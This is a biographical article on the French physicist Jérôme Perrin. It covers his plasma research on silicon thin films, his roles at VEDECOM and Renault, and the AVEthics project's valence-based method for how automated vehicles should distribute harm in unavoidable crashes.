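# Jérôme Perrin: physicist, scientific director at Renault and member of France's digital ethics committee

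## Career from CNRS researcher to scientific director of Renault

Jérôme Perrin is a French physicist who became scientific director of the carmaker Renault in July 2014. He later sat on the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), the French pilot committee on digital ethics, which began work in December 2019. He matters to the French debate on automated vehicles, in which software and sensors take over the driving, because he belonged to the small working group behind the committee's opinion on their ethics, *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021). The core of that group consisted of two rapporteurs and four ordinary members.

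The debate over automated vehicles is about who answers for an accident when nobody was driving, what a car may record about the people in and around it, and whether software should ever choose between victims. Perrin came to these questions late, after well over a decade of public research on plasmas and some twenty years in industry. The CCNE, the national bioethics committee whose website hosts the CNPEN's pages, describes him as interested in the moral questions that automated vehicles raise and, beyond cars, in "the ethics of caring through technology". Statements by Perrin alone are scarce, and most of the ethics texts that bear his name also bear other names.

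The fullest account of Perrin's career is a paragraph on EU Agenda, a site that lists European policy events, introducing him as a speaker at a summit on AI and ethics in November 2016. Speakers usually supply such paragraphs themselves, so this one is probably close to his own account. Other documents confirm his laboratory, his field of research and his title at Renault. Only the biography gives the dates of his moves in 1997, 2001 and 2007, though nothing contradicts them.

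### Training and the CNRS

Perrin entered École polytechnique, one of the most selective schools in France, in 1974 and graduated with an engineering degree in 1977. He then turned to physics and received his doctorate in 1983 from Paris VII, later named the University of Paris Denis Diderot.

The biography lists "PhD and professor accreditation" under 1983, but Perrin very probably took a single degree that year, which the biography splits in two for foreign readers. French academics now take a doctorate and then, usually years later, the *habilitation à diriger des recherches*, which allows them to supervise theses and apply for a professor's chair. A 1984 reform introduced both the habilitation and the modern doctorate. Before then, the highest degree was the *doctorat d'État*, a long thesis that by itself qualified its holder for a professorship. The six years between Perrin's diploma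 and doctorate are consistent with a thesis of that kind. So is the title "Doctor of Science in Physics" in the CCNE notice, a literal translation of *docteur ès sciences*, the title the old degree conferred. No thesis catalogue entry has been found to confirm this.

He was probably publishing before he had his doctorate. *Silane dissociation mechanisms and thin film formation* (Drevillon, Huc and colleagues, 1980), a three-page article on the gas from which a plasma deposits thin films of silicon, has six signatories, including a "J. Perrin". The initial and common surname alone would prove little, but Jérôme Perrin published on the same subject under his full name ten years later, so a namesake is unlikely.

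In these years Perrin worked for the CNRS, the national centre for scientific research and France's largest public research body. It recruits scientists to permanent posts and places many of them in laboratories on university campuses. In *Deposition of amorphous silicon alloys* (Perrin, 1990), his address is a CNRS laboratory for the physics of interfaces and thin films at École polytechnique in Palaiseau, south of Paris, where he had trained. This was not unusual, since the school shared 21 of its 22 laboratories with the CNRS, according to École polytechnique's *À la croisée de la physique et de la santé* (2018). The biography does not include the date he joined the CNRS.

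### From plasma reactors to hydrogen

In 1997 Perrin left public research for the Balzers and Leybold group, a maker of vacuum and coating equipment that now trades as Oerlikon. According to EU Agenda, he was research and development director for plasma reactors, which coat large plates of glass for flat screens and solar panels. In these reactors, an electrical discharge breaks up a gas, and the fragments settle on the glass as a thin film. Perrin had studied this process for most of the previous twenty years, and his 1990 paper opens with the use of such films in solar cells. He was now responsible for equipment that produced the films on an industrial scale.

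In 2001, he became a research and development programme director at Air Liquide, the French industrial gas producer. His programmes dealt in particular with hydrogen and fuel cells, which combine hydrogen with oxygen to produce electricity and can power a vehicle's motor.

Perrin may well have collaborated with Air Liquide's researchers more than ten years before he joined the company. In the 1990 paper he wrote that "we" had recently analysed an abrupt change in the way discharges in two silicon-bearing gases behave, which makes the film grow much faster. *A-Si:H deposition from SiH4 and Si2H6 rf-discharges*, a journal article on exactly this transition, has two institutional affiliations, Air Liquide and Institut polytechnique de Paris, the university group to which his old school now belongs. The gases and subject match closely, though this may not be the work he meant.

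Renault hired him in 2007 as a vice-president in charge of advanced engineering projects to reduce the energy consumption and environmental impact of vehicles, with electric cars as the longer-term aim. He had already worked in the related field of hydrogen and fuel cells, but Renault was a different kind of employer. Renault Group's *Luc Julia, world-renowned expert in Artificial Intelligence, joins Groupe Renault* (2021) puts the group's sales for 2021 at 2.7 million vehicles and its staff at nearly 111,000. His work did not involve self-driving software until his next post.

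### VEDECOM

In June 2012 Perrin became director and general manager of VEDECOM, a new research institute at Versailles-Satory, south-west of Paris. The name is a contraction of the French for "carbon-free and communicating vehicle and its mobility".

The institute began with Mov'eo, an association of car-industry firms and laboratories that dates from 2006. In 2010 ten partners, including Renault, Peugeot-Citroën, the parts maker Valeo and several engineering schools, set up a foundation called Mov'eoTec, from which VEDECOM developed. The state then chose VEDECOM for support under its "investment for the future" programme. According to *Birth of VeDeCoM in France*, a March 2012 report on the trade blog CESA Automotive Electronics, the institute had 44 members, including carmakers and their suppliers, the electricity company EDF, start-ups, public research bodies such as the computer science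 institute INRIA, and local authorities. The report said that 280 people were expected to be working there within three years, on a budget of €300 million.

VEDECOM dates its creation to February 2014, twenty months after Perrin's appointment. The two dates are compatible if the state selected the project first and the institute was formally founded later, as often happens with such bodies. In that case, Perrin spent most of his two years setting up the institute and only about the last five months running it in its final form.

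A slide presentation from March 2014 gives a good picture of the place under his direction. VeDeCoM, as the institute then spelled its name, had 45 members and 15 internal projects in three domains:

- Vehicle electrification covered motors, power electronics, the cooling of components and the reliability of battery packs. The institute described the challenge as a hundredfold rise in production volume and a cut in cost to one fifth.
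- Driving delegation and connectivity covered the "autonomous vehicle" itself, communication between vehicles, and the robustness of the systems on board. One project asked whether people would accept new vehicles and new ways of using them.
- Shared mobility and energy covered the design of streets and stations, digital services for travellers, and the sharing of energy.

The institute used "driving delegation" as a general term for everything from assistance systems to self-driving cars. Seven years later the CNPEN, with Perrin among its members, called the French equivalent inappropriate because people delegate decisions to other people, and a machine is not a person.

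The institute also took part in research outside these 15 projects, with partners elsewhere in France and Europe. The slides include budgets for three of these outside projects, which all began in the last year of Perrin's term.

| Subject | Coordinator | Duration | Total cost | VEDECOM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging electric vehicles from the road | ICCS (Greece) | January 2014 to December 2017 | €9.0 million | €1.18 million |
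| Passenger and freight traffic in cities | Grand Lyon | November 2013 to October 2016 | €13.0 million | €0.86 million |
| A common standard for travel data | VEDECOM | January 2014 to June 2017 | €2.9 million | €0.61 million |

In the first of these, a moving electric car would send the road a request for power. A control system would authorise and bill it, and charging points in the road would switch on as the car passed over them. VEDECOM's three shares total about €2.7 million over periods of three to four years, less than one percent of the €300 million planned in 2012. Unless that plan was far too optimistic, most of the institute's work was on its own projects. It also belonged to a European network of experts on the deployment of automated vehicles, so by 2014 Perrin was running an organisation in which automated driving was a main research area.

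The French government's *VEDECOM* page describes VEDECOM as a foundation in which car and aerospace companies, infrastructure operators, university laboratories and local authorities work together, with a role in the state's industrial plan for autonomous vehicles. Some of its managers came from member companies. Perrin came from Renault and later returned there, and Peugeot-Citroën's parent group seconded Luc Marbach to VEDECOM as director general in October 2016, according to Qualcomm's short biography, *Luc Marbach*.

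VEDECOM still exists. Université Gustave Eiffel (2025) announced in September that it had taken over as the foundation's host institution, alongside Renault and the engineering schools ESTACA and ESIGELEC. The university calls itself a founding member, although it opened only in 2020, because it inherited its membership from IFSTTAR, a transport research institute that merged into it. In 2026 VEDECOM listed its main activities as electromobility, connected and automated mobility, travel behaviour and training, so two of the three domains from Perrin's time remain almost unchanged.

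### Scientific director of Renault

Perrin returned to Renault in July 2014 as vice-president and scientific director. For at least his first months in the post, Rémi Bastien ran the company's research. Bastien was vice-president for research and innovation from 2009 to 2015, according to *Rémi Bastien*, a biography on the website of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

*Taking inspiration from nature to develop a sustainable automotive industry*, an undated magazine piece in which Perrin explained how Renault drew on the study of living things, illustrates part of a scientific director's work at a carmaker. The editors write in their introduction that research on insects might lead to cars that clean themselves or have better collision-avoidance devices, and that automated vehicles might one day interact like fish in a shoal. The comparison with fish is attractive to an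 engineer because a shoal moves together without a central controller, as each fish adjusts its speed and direction to those of its neighbours. Cars that exchanged signals with those around them could in principle do the same.

None of this was near production, and the introduction refers to what may "one day" happen. The piece shows Perrin working well outside Renault's engineering departments, following fields as remote from car-making as entomology and explaining to the public what a carmaker might want from them. As a physicist with a long publication record, he was a natural choice for this work. It is unclear how much say he had over budgets or over what went into Renault's cars.

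Perrin's apparent successor, Luc Julia, has described a rather different job. Renault appointed Julia, a computer scientist and co-creator of Apple's voice assistant Siri, as Group Chief Scientific Officer on 22 April 2021. The French trade publication ActuIA called him *directeur scientifique*, Perrin's title in French. His duties were to help draw up and carry out Renault Group's technology roadmap, oversee research and development in artificial intelligence, connectivity and software, and spread a "Tech culture" through the company. In a 2025 interview in Capgemini Research Institute's *Rewiring today's factories to code tomorrow's cars*, Julia said that his mandate was not fixed and that he could bring software practices into any department. He preferred projects with quick results and reusable parts, and estimated that he stopped about 70 percent of projects within a year. The job seems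 to depend on who holds it, so Julia's account is a poor guide to Perrin's daily work.

It is harder to establish when Perrin left. Renault's announcement of Julia's appointment names no predecessor, and no dated notice of Perrin's departure has been found. The undated CCNE notice describes him as both scientific director and a member of the CNPEN, so it must have been written after the committee was created. CNPEN (2022) lists him as a member for the period from December 2019 to July 2020. If the notice was accurate when posted, and if Julia took over the same post, Perrin held it until at least December 2019 and gave it up by April 2021. Both conditions are plausible but uncertain. Renault could have left the post empty for a time, or redefined it for Julia.

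The CNPEN adopted its opinion on automated vehicles on 7 April 2021, fifteen days before Renault announced Julia's appointment. Perrin may still have been a Renault executive at the time, or he may have already left. In the annexes, the CNPEN named the employer of each outside expert it had heard, including a road-safety specialist from Renault, but did not give employers for its own members.

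## Plasma research on how silicon films grow

Perrin spent his years at École polytechnique studying which gas fragments build films of hydrogenated amorphous silicon, and how. The films are usually less than a micrometre thick, and their atoms form no regular crystal. Most of the silicon atoms still bond to four neighbours, as in a crystal, but some bond to only three and keep an unpaired electron, known as a dangling bond. These defects trap electric charge. Hydrogen removes most of them by bonding with the unpaired electron.

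Bourée and Roca i Cabarrocas (2007), in *Reflets de la physique*, date the start of thin-film silicon solar cells to 1975, when two British researchers, Spear and Le Comber, showed that they could control the electrical properties of amorphous silicon made from silane by adding small amounts of other elements. About one atom in ten in their films was hydrogen. The material absorbs visible light five to ten times as strongly as crystalline silicon, so a very thin layer is enough. It forms at 100 to 300 °C, which allows manufacturers to use cheap glass or plastic as a base. Its main weakness is that light creates new defects in it, which lower a cell's efficiency. In 2005 amorphous silicon accounted for 4.7 percent of world solar cell production. Makers of flat screens also use it.

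In the 1980s, Perrin's CNRS team was called "synthesis of thin films for energy", which suggests that its main purpose was solar cells.

### From silane to film

The usual reactor has two flat electrodes facing each other in a vacuum chamber, with silane (SiH4) flowing between them at low pressure. A voltage that alternates 13.56 million times a second accelerates free electrons in the gas. When a fast electron hits a silane molecule, it can break off one or more hydrogen atoms and leave SiH3, SiH2, SiH or a bare silicon atom. These fragments, called radicals, react far more readily than silane. Some collisions also produce ions.

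Many of the radicals then react in the gas before they reach the electrodes. SiH2 reacts quickly with silane to form disilane (Si2H6), a stable molecule. SiH3 can collide with silane repeatedly and remain SiH3, at most swapping a hydrogen atom, so it accumulates and a large share of it reaches the electrodes. Hoefnagels, Barrell and colleagues (2003), in *Temperature Dependence of the SiH3 Surface Reactivity During Plasma Deposition of a-Si:H*, checked this at Eindhoven University of Technology by varying the silane pressure and timing how fast the radicals disappeared. Reactions in the gas consumed silicon atoms but not SiH3.

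The surface of the growing film is largely covered with hydrogen. An SiH3 radical that reaches it may bounce off, or it may bond to a silicon atom and become part of the film. It may also pull a hydrogen atom from the surface and leave as silane, or pair with another SiH3 and leave as disilane. Physicists call these last two processes recombination.

The surface reaction probability, β, is the chance that an arriving radical reacts instead of bouncing off. The sticking probability, s, is the chance that it joins the film. The difference, β − s, is the chance of recombination. A film's growth rate depends on s and on the number of arriving radicals, so measuring it is not enough to determine how many radicals reacted and left again.

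### The experiment with SiH3

An ordinary discharge is a poor place to measure either number, because it makes several radicals at once and bombards the film with ions. Perrin and Broekhuizen (1987), in *Modelling of Hg(3P1) Photosensitization of SiH4 and Surface Reactions of the SiH3 Radical*, used light and mercury vapour instead. Mercury atoms absorb ultraviolet light and pass the energy on to silane molecules when they collide with them. This is enough to split off a hydrogen atom, which can take another hydrogen atom from a second silane molecule, so both steps yield SiH3. (The paper's reference list also gives Perrin's 1983 thesis as a *doctorat d'État*, which confirms that he took the old higher degree.)

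Ton Broekhuizen and Perrin ran the experiment in a parallel-plate reactor, with the film at 40 to 350 °C, and combined it with a model of the reactions in the gas and on the surface. At 100 °C they found that β was 0.1 ± 0.01 and s was about a quarter of β. Of 1,000 SiH3 radicals hitting the film at that temperature, about 900 bounce off, 75 recombine and leave, and 25 join the film. Both probabilities rose with temperature, and β reached 0.21 at 350 °C.

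Perrin and Broekhuizen explained the rise with a precursor-state model. In such a model, the radical does not have to react at the spot where it lands. Weak forces hold it close to the surface for a short time, and it wanders from place to place in this "precursor" state until it escapes, recombines or finds a dangling bond. If every arriving radical enters this state, then

β = k(reaction) / [k(reaction) + k(escape)],

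where each k is a rate per unit of time. Heat speeds up escape as well as reaction, so β can rise only if heat speeds up reaction more. In this simple version, Perrin's figures imply that the ratio of reaction to escape went from one to nine at 100 °C to roughly one to four at 350 °C.

The model accounts for the measurements, but a rise in β with temperature is fairly weak evidence for it, since other mechanisms could produce the same rise. The rise also turned out to be in doubt.

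Hoefnagels and colleagues used a more direct method to measure β for SiH3 in a working plasma. They briefly increased the amount of SiH3 at regular intervals and tracked its decay by measuring how much laser light it absorbed in a cavity between mirrors. From 50 to 450 °C, β stayed at 0.30 ± 0.03, which is three times Perrin's value at 100 °C and well above his value at 350 °C. *The a-Si:H growth mechanism* (2003), also from Eindhoven, adds that the surface changed drastically over the same range, even though β did not. The surface carried mostly SiH3 groups at low temperatures and mostly single hydrogen atoms bound to silicon at high temperatures.

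Hoefnagels and colleagues suggested a two-step mechanism. An arriving SiH3 radical pulls a hydrogen atom off the surface, leaving a dangling bond, and a later SiH3 attaches there. The first step limits the growth rate and does not depend on temperature. If these were the only reactions, one radical would leave for every one that stayed, and s would be half of β. Perrin found that three left for every one that stayed at 100 °C, so his reactor must have lost radicals in some other way too, perhaps in pairs as disilane.

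It is not clear why the values of β differ so much. The gas at Eindhoven was at about 1,500 K, whereas Perrin's reactor had no discharge to heat the gas, and hotter radicals may react more easily on impact. Ion bombardment is a less likely explanation. *Contribution of ions to the growth of amorphous, polymorphous, and microcrystalline silicon thin films* (Hamers, Fontcuberta i Morral and colleagues, 2000) reports a β of 0.29 for the radical that builds amorphous films in a hot-wire reactor, which breaks up silane with a heated filament and produces essentially only radicals. The later figure of about 0.3 looks more reliable for practical reactors. Perrin was right that most SiH3 radicals bounce off, but his values were probably too low for those conditions, and the temperature dependence may not apply there.

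Perrin continued to work on the problem. In 1989 he and four co-authors published work on how diborane, a gas used to add boron to the film, affects the sticking and recombination of SiH3. By 1998 he was publishing surface reaction probabilities for hydrogen atoms and for radicals containing carbon.

### Which radical builds the film

The mercury experiment showed that SiH3 can form a film, but it could not show that SiH3 contributes most of the growth in a real discharge, where other radicals are present. Specialists disagreed about this around 1990. Perrin favoured SiH3 in his review of the subject, while a 1990 paper in *Applied Physics Letters* argued that SiH2 was responsible and that SiH3 played a negligible role.

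SiH2 was worth taking seriously because it can insert itself directly between a silicon atom and its hydrogen, so it can stick almost anywhere on a surface covered with hydrogen. SiH3 needs a dangling bond to attach to, and such a surface has few of them. But SiH2 reacts so readily with silane that few SiH2 radicals should reach the surface unless the pressure is very low.

The dispute therefore depends on how many of each radical reach the film and how likely each is to stick. If every SiH2 radical sticks and only 25 in 1,000 SiH3 radicals do, as Perrin found at 100 °C, 40 SiH3 radicals must arrive for each SiH2 to contribute equally. With the Eindhoven β of 0.30, about seven would be enough if half of the reacting radicals stick. The later measurement contradicts Perrin's value but makes his case for SiH3 easier to defend.

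Most of the later evidence supports the same conclusion. Kessels, Smets and colleagues (2000) measured radicals in a plasma of argon, hydrogen and silane and found that film quality improved markedly as the contribution of SiH3 rose and that of more reactive radicals fell. The β of 0.29 in the hot-wire reactor also fits SiH3. A radical that stuck almost anywhere should have a β close to 1, as Hoefnagels and colleagues found for silicon atoms.

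*Role of H3+ ions in deposition of silicon thin films from SiH4/H2 discharges* (2021), from Institut polytechnique de Paris and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, compared a computer model with films grown at various pressures from gas containing 2 to 10 percent silane. SiH3 contributed most to the calculated deposition rates. The model matched the measured rates only when it also included the etching (removal) of silicon from the film, mainly by H3+ ions. This result is weaker evidence on the dispute than the measurements are, because the modellers had to supply the surface reactions themselves.

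Specialists now generally agree with Perrin, at least for good films. Bakos, Valipa and Maroudas write in *Analysis of Chemical Reactions between Radical Growth Precursors* that manufacturers typically deposit device-quality films under conditions where SiH3 dominates. They also describe SiH3 as reacting either where it first touches the surface or after diffusing across it, which is compatible with part of Perrin's precursor model. SiH2 could still play a large role under other conditions, though the resulting films are likely to be worse.

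### Dust in the plasma

Manufacturers want films to grow fast, and breaking up more silane speeds growth, but beyond a certain point silicon particles form in the gas. Researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich warned in *Observation of dust particle growth and fallout in RF-excited silane discharges* that particles falling onto a film could severely damage its properties. According to *The formation and behavior of particle in silane discharges*, small increases in pressure, growth rate or the gap between the electrodes can raise the density of particles by orders of magnitude.

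In the 1990s Perrin represented École polytechnique in a joint European programme on the problem, with groups from Orléans, Lausanne and Eindhoven. Bouchoule, Boufendi and colleagues (1996), in *Formation of dense submicronic clouds in low pressure Ar-SiH4 RF reactor*, gave the Orléans group's account of how the particles form in a mixture of argon and a little silane:

1. Negative ions grow by reacting with silane. The electric field keeps them away from the walls, so they have time to become large.
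2. Crystals about 2 nanometres across accumulate in the plasma.
3. Once there are enough of them, they clump together rapidly and form particles 40 to 50 nanometres across.
4. The particles now carry enough negative charge to repel one another. They stop merging and continue to grow as amorphous silicon settles on them, just as it would on a glass plate.

The third step was the hardest to explain, because Bouchoule and colleagues calculated that neutral crystals would collide too rarely to produce the 10-nanometre particles they had observed after one second. They concluded that electric charge probably played a major part. The clumping also greatly changed the plasma. The discharge had broken up at most 30 percent of the silane after one second, but at least 80 percent after 20 seconds. Bouchoule and colleagues linked this change to a transition that Perrin and J. P. Boeuf had described,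 probably the same abrupt change in silane discharges that Perrin discussed in his 1990 paper.

The Orléans paper credits Perrin as a collaborator, not an author, and cites a 1994 article by him and three colleagues for the idea that clusters grow through ions. Lausanne researchers observed the chains of negative ions directly. *Modeling of the formation and transport of nanoparticles in silane plasmas* later assumed the same route without testing it. In that model, a few thousand large negative ions, typically containing 12 silicon atoms each, go into one particle.

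Bourée and Roca i Cabarrocas, who worked at the École polytechnique laboratory, describe how researchers there later made use of the dust by incorporating tiny crystals from the plasma into growing films. The resulting material withstood light better than ordinary amorphous silicon and gave solar cells with an efficiency close to 10 percent.

### Reactors for large plates

When Perrin moved to Balzers and Leybold in 1997, screen makers were planning to work on glass plates of about one square metre. *Capacitively coupled RF-plasma reactor and method for manufacturing workpieces* (Perrin, Elyaakoubi and Schmitt, 2006) describes a reactor for such plates. The European patent was granted in 2006, but the original American application dates from 17 January 1997, so Perrin must have been working on the reactor with his co-inventors either before he joined the company or in his first days there.

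The invention deals with the ions that strike the plate. A thin layer next to each electrode, the sheath, accelerates positive ions towards it, and the larger the voltage across the sheath, the harder they hit. Some etching processes need hard impacts, while other processes suffer damage from them. In a small reactor engineers control the impacts by making one electrode smaller than the other. The two sheaths behave like capacitors in series whose thickness grows with voltage, which leads to the relation

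V1 / V2 = (A2 / A1)^n,

where V is the voltage across each sheath, A is the area of each electrode, and n is between 1.5 and 2 for most processes in electronics. If n is 2 and one electrode has half the area of the other, the smaller one gets 80 percent of the voltage.

This method fails for large plates. The electrodes must stay between 1 and 10 centimetres apart, so when they are a metre wide they are almost equal in area, and the voltage splits almost evenly. Perrin and his co-inventors calculated that an ordinary reactor with plates more than 40 centimetres wide could not put more than 60 percent of the voltage on one side. They proposed dividing one electrode into many small, insulated pieces, such as strips or squares, and connecting alternate pieces to two different voltages. If the pattern repeats over a distance no greater than the gap between the electrodes, the plate receives the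 average effect of the many small discharges. Operators can then adjust the bombardment by changing the strength or timing of the voltages, without resizing the electrodes.

Patent Leaderboard, a site that lists American patents by inventor, also names Perrin as co-inventor of a process for treating workpieces in a vacuum and another for handling them. These patents show that his work extended beyond the chemistry of silane to the machinery as a whole.

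His earlier research on β and s was still useful because an engineer who knows both can estimate how fast a film will grow and how even it will be. A radical that usually bounces off can spread across a plate before it sticks, whereas one that sticks at first contact tends to leave more silicon close to where it formed. Perrin and colleagues (2000), in *The physics of plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition for large-area coating*, brought these subjects together in a review of reactors for screens and solar cells. They attributed the film's properties largely to the radicals, ion bombardment and dust, and its evenness to gas flow, the voltage along the electrodes and disturbances at the reactor's edges.

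Uneven voltage becomes a problem at the upper end of the frequencies they considered, about 100 MHz. Radio waves at that frequency have a wavelength of only 3 metres in a vacuum, so the voltage can vary noticeably across a one-metre electrode. At the usual 13.56 MHz, the wavelength is 22 metres and the effect is much smaller.

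## The AVEthics project and ethics in the design of vehicle software

Perrin's earliest known text on ethics is *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, a short paper he signed for Renault in 2016 with five researchers. It sets out the plan of AVEthics, a project to propose rules for how a car's software should treat the people around it. One of the five, Ebru Dogan of VEDECOM, coordinated the project. The other four were Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, Stéphane Chauvier, of the philosophy faculty at Paris-Sorbonne, and Katherine Evans and Petria Hadjixenophontos, who were each affiliated with both VEDECOM and one of these two universities.

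Perrin is listed last and is the only author from a carmaker. Three of his five co-authors listed VEDECOM as an affiliation, and he had directed it until 2014, which probably explains how he became a co-author. The paper has one part each on philosophy, robotics and psychology, the disciplines of the academic partners, so no passage can safely be credited to him.

His role in the project is even less clear. *Ethics policy for automated vehicles* (Dogan, 2016), a summary for the French research funding agency ANR, lists VEDECOM and the two university groups as partners, but not Renault. The agency gave €149,825 for 36 months from September 2016, or about €50,000 a year, which is not much for work in three disciplines.

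### What the 2016 paper proposed

Dogan and colleagues used "social agent" to mean a vehicle that makes decisions to regulate its interactions with other road users, in traffic that still includes human drivers. They wrote that an automated vehicle has no sense of ethics and cannot reason its way to non-trivial choices. But it drives on open roads among many different people, and its passengers entrust their safety to it, so its decisions affect people much as a driver's do.

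They worried most about decisions in dilemmas, where every available manoeuvre leads to an accident and harms someone. Human drivers in these situations react in a split second and explain themselves afterwards, whereas a car follows instructions that somebody wrote with plenty of time to think, perhaps years before the accident. In 2016 there was no agreed strategy for such crashes, and the software consisted mostly of the highway code.

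Engineers who want to build a moral robot often try to program a theory such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism. Dogan and colleagues thought the choice of theory was arbitrary and, worse, that nobody knows how to build the capacities people use to think morally. They preferred software that responds to the morally important features of particular cases. They admitted that cases are hard to separate from principles, since a car that hits a dog to spare a cyclist must already have a rule that human life is worth more.

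Their solution was the "valence", a term from a 1938 study of driving. The software would sort everything it perceived into categories and give each category a number, which the control algorithms would take into account. The car itself would have a special value, because an ethics of self-sacrifice may not suit a vehicle with people inside. This system probably does not avoid the need for principles, since a number that makes a cyclist count for more than a dog expresses the same rule in another form.

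Such an ethics policy would therefore contain a list of categories, a value for each and a method for weighing them. Engineers would have to use the result to set the vehicle's speed, braking, following distance and steering. They would also have to make each decision traceable, since insurers and courts would ask about it.

The robotics part of the project dealt with uncertainty about what the car detects and about where its steering will take it. The team planned to compare several mathematical methods for handling the first kind, including Bayesian ones, and to look for the best action under both. It would then build a "serious game" linked to a driving simulator and test the rules on human drivers.

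For the psychology part, the team planned user surveys and further tests with the game to learn which principles people would accept. Dogan and colleagues recognized that people might not approve of a car just because it was safer. They cited research finding that people who know little about a technology rely on their trust in its promoters, and that evidence of competence stops being persuasive once people see a question as moral. If so, a carmaker cannot win approval with accident statistics alone.

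According to the paper's conclusion, a car's harmful decisions should not contradict the interests of "the end users or the principal stakeholders". This wording is awkward in a text signed by a carmaker, because carmakers are among those stakeholders, while a pedestrian is not obviously an end user. Earlier in the paper, artificial ethics was supposed to be sensitive to the rights and needs of everyone the car might affect.

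### The ethical valence method

The main results came out in October 2020. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) presented the Ethical Valence Theory. Evans, Nelson de Moura, Chauvier, Chatila and Dogan wrote it, along with a companion paper for an engineering symposium that month, *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020). Perrin is not an author of either paper.

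In this theory everyone near the car has a claim to safety, which is stronger the worse the likely injury. A valence adds weight to the claim according to who the person is, and reflects what the public finds acceptable. The car chooses a manoeuvre in five steps:

1. The software checks each manoeuvre against three duties: to keep its passengers out of danger, to keep other people out of danger, and to obey the traffic rules. If every manoeuvre breaks at least one of them, the ethical procedure replaces the ordinary one.
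2. For each possible collision it calculates the harm to each road user as h = c × |v(after) − v(before)|, where v is velocity and c is a constant that stands for vulnerability.
3. It multiplies each harm by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected harm. In the published example, the car follows its intended path with a probability of 0.8 and slips to the path on either side with a probability of 0.1 each.
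4. It ranks the road users by valence. In a sample ranking, pedestrians up to 18 come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers.
5. It applies a "moral profile". Under *risk-averse altruism* the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk. Under *threshold egoism* it protects its passengers unless this puts someone of higher valence at severe risk.

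A risk counts as severe when the difference in speed at impact exceeds a threshold, where the chance of serious injury is typically 10 percent. The threshold is 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h) for a pedestrian and 7.78 metres per second (28 km/h) for a frontal crash.

Evans and colleagues worked through a case in which an automated car carrying one young and two adult passengers is travelling at 54 km/h. A young pedestrian is straight ahead, an oncoming car carrying one young and one old passenger is on the left, and a wall is on the right. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the automated car has the lowest.

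| Manoeuvre | Speed difference at impact (m/s) | Expected harm to the automated car | Expected harm to the other car | Expected harm to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into the other car | 23.1 | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| Straight on, into the pedestrian | 14.1 | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| Right, into the wall | 14.2 | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

The pedestrian's 1.57 in the last row is the one-in-ten chance that the car aims for the wall and hits the pedestrian anyway.

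All three collisions exceed the limits. Under risk-averse altruism, sparing the pedestrian would put the passengers at severe risk, so the car minimises harm to the passengers and hits the pedestrian. Under threshold egoism, giving the passengers priority would create a severe risk for people who rank above them, so the car hits the wall. At 27 km/h, the pedestrian and wall collisions both fall below the limits, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian.

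At the higher speed, the "altruistic" car runs over a young pedestrian and the "egoistic" one does not, which a buyer would hardly expect from the names. This happens because the rule uses a cut-off: once every option is severe, it counts only one side's harm. Evans and colleagues noted that the choices invert and that designers could imagine any number of compromises between the two profiles.

They acknowledged other weaknesses. Software cannot determine how passengers are sitting or how well a particular car will withstand a crash, so its estimates of harm are rough. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions by personal features, so the sample ranking by age would break its rules. Designers could instead rank people only by type, such as cyclist or pedestrian, but the ranking would then reflect public opinion less closely. Some criteria would also have perverse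 effects. If cars steered towards motorcyclists with helmets because they are more likely to survive, riders would have a reason not to wear helmets.

The article covers only part of the 2016 plan. Its calculations assume that the car knows everyone's position perfectly, which leaves out much of the uncertainty that the robotics part was supposed to address. The ranking draws on other researchers' surveys, and the article includes no results from the game or from user tests.

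Two doctoral projects at the Sorbonne addressed the same subject, one in philosophy and one in robotics. The first led to Evans's *The Implementation of Ethical Decision Procedures in Autonomous Systems* (2021). De Moura carried out the second under Chatila. *Governing Automated Vehicle Behavior* (EDITE de Paris) describes the project's aim as a decision-making system that minimises risk and damage when a collision becomes inevitable.

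Evans, de Moura and colleagues revised the theory in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), again without Perrin. The 2016 paper had treated the car as a "modular artificial moral agent", but four of the five researchers who wrote the 2020 paper now rejected the idea of a moral machine altogether. They imagined a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, but its behaviour is discriminatory, and its designers have to prevent that. On this view, ethics is a limit that people impose on a machine's effects.

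They also added valences to rules for dilemmas that de Moura and colleagues had proposed in 2020. The utilitarian rule chooses the manoeuvre with the smallest sum of expected harms, each multiplied by a weight for valence. Even without the weights, the result depends on whether somebody decides to count each car once or every passenger separately. If each car counts once, the figures in the table total 14.2 for the wall and 16.7 for hitting the pedestrian, so the car hits the wall. If every passenger counts, the totals are 39.5 for the wall and 23.3 for the pedestrian, so the car runs the pedestrian over.

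Another rule, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the largest expected harm to any one road user. It also forbids the car from breaking the traffic code or endangering bystanders, for example by driving onto the pavement. In the 2020 article on the valence theory, avoiding harm had taken priority over the traffic code.

### Are dilemmas worth the attention?

Many engineers think research on whom a car should hit is misguided. They argue that a well-designed car should almost never face such a dilemma, and that if it does, the software should spend the remaining moments braking and steering to soften the crash. In their view, the research draws effort away from ordinary safety.

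The usual reply is that rare dilemmas still happen. *Sample Project*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development page about the Moral Machine (an online survey on whom a car should spare), notes that some inevitable accidents will force a trade-off between, say, a pedestrian and a passenger. This is true, but it does not show that the problem deserves much time.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia whose work Perrin and his co-authors cited in 2016, argues that all driving creates risk and that a car constantly distributes this risk among road users. He makes the argument in the abstract of a talk for the CASE Initiative, which deals with AI in society and ethics, where he concedes that engineers often dismiss trolley cases as impractical. A car overtaking a cyclist, for example, can leave a wide gap and move closer to oncoming traffic, or do the reverse, and either choice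 favours one person over another even if nobody is hurt.

The 2023 version of the valence method fits this answer much better than the 2020 original. The original applied valences only in dilemmas, but in 2023 Evans and colleagues also included them in the calculation for normal driving, where they increase the penalty for coming close to people with strong claims. The car then slows down or keeps its distance long before a collision is imminent.

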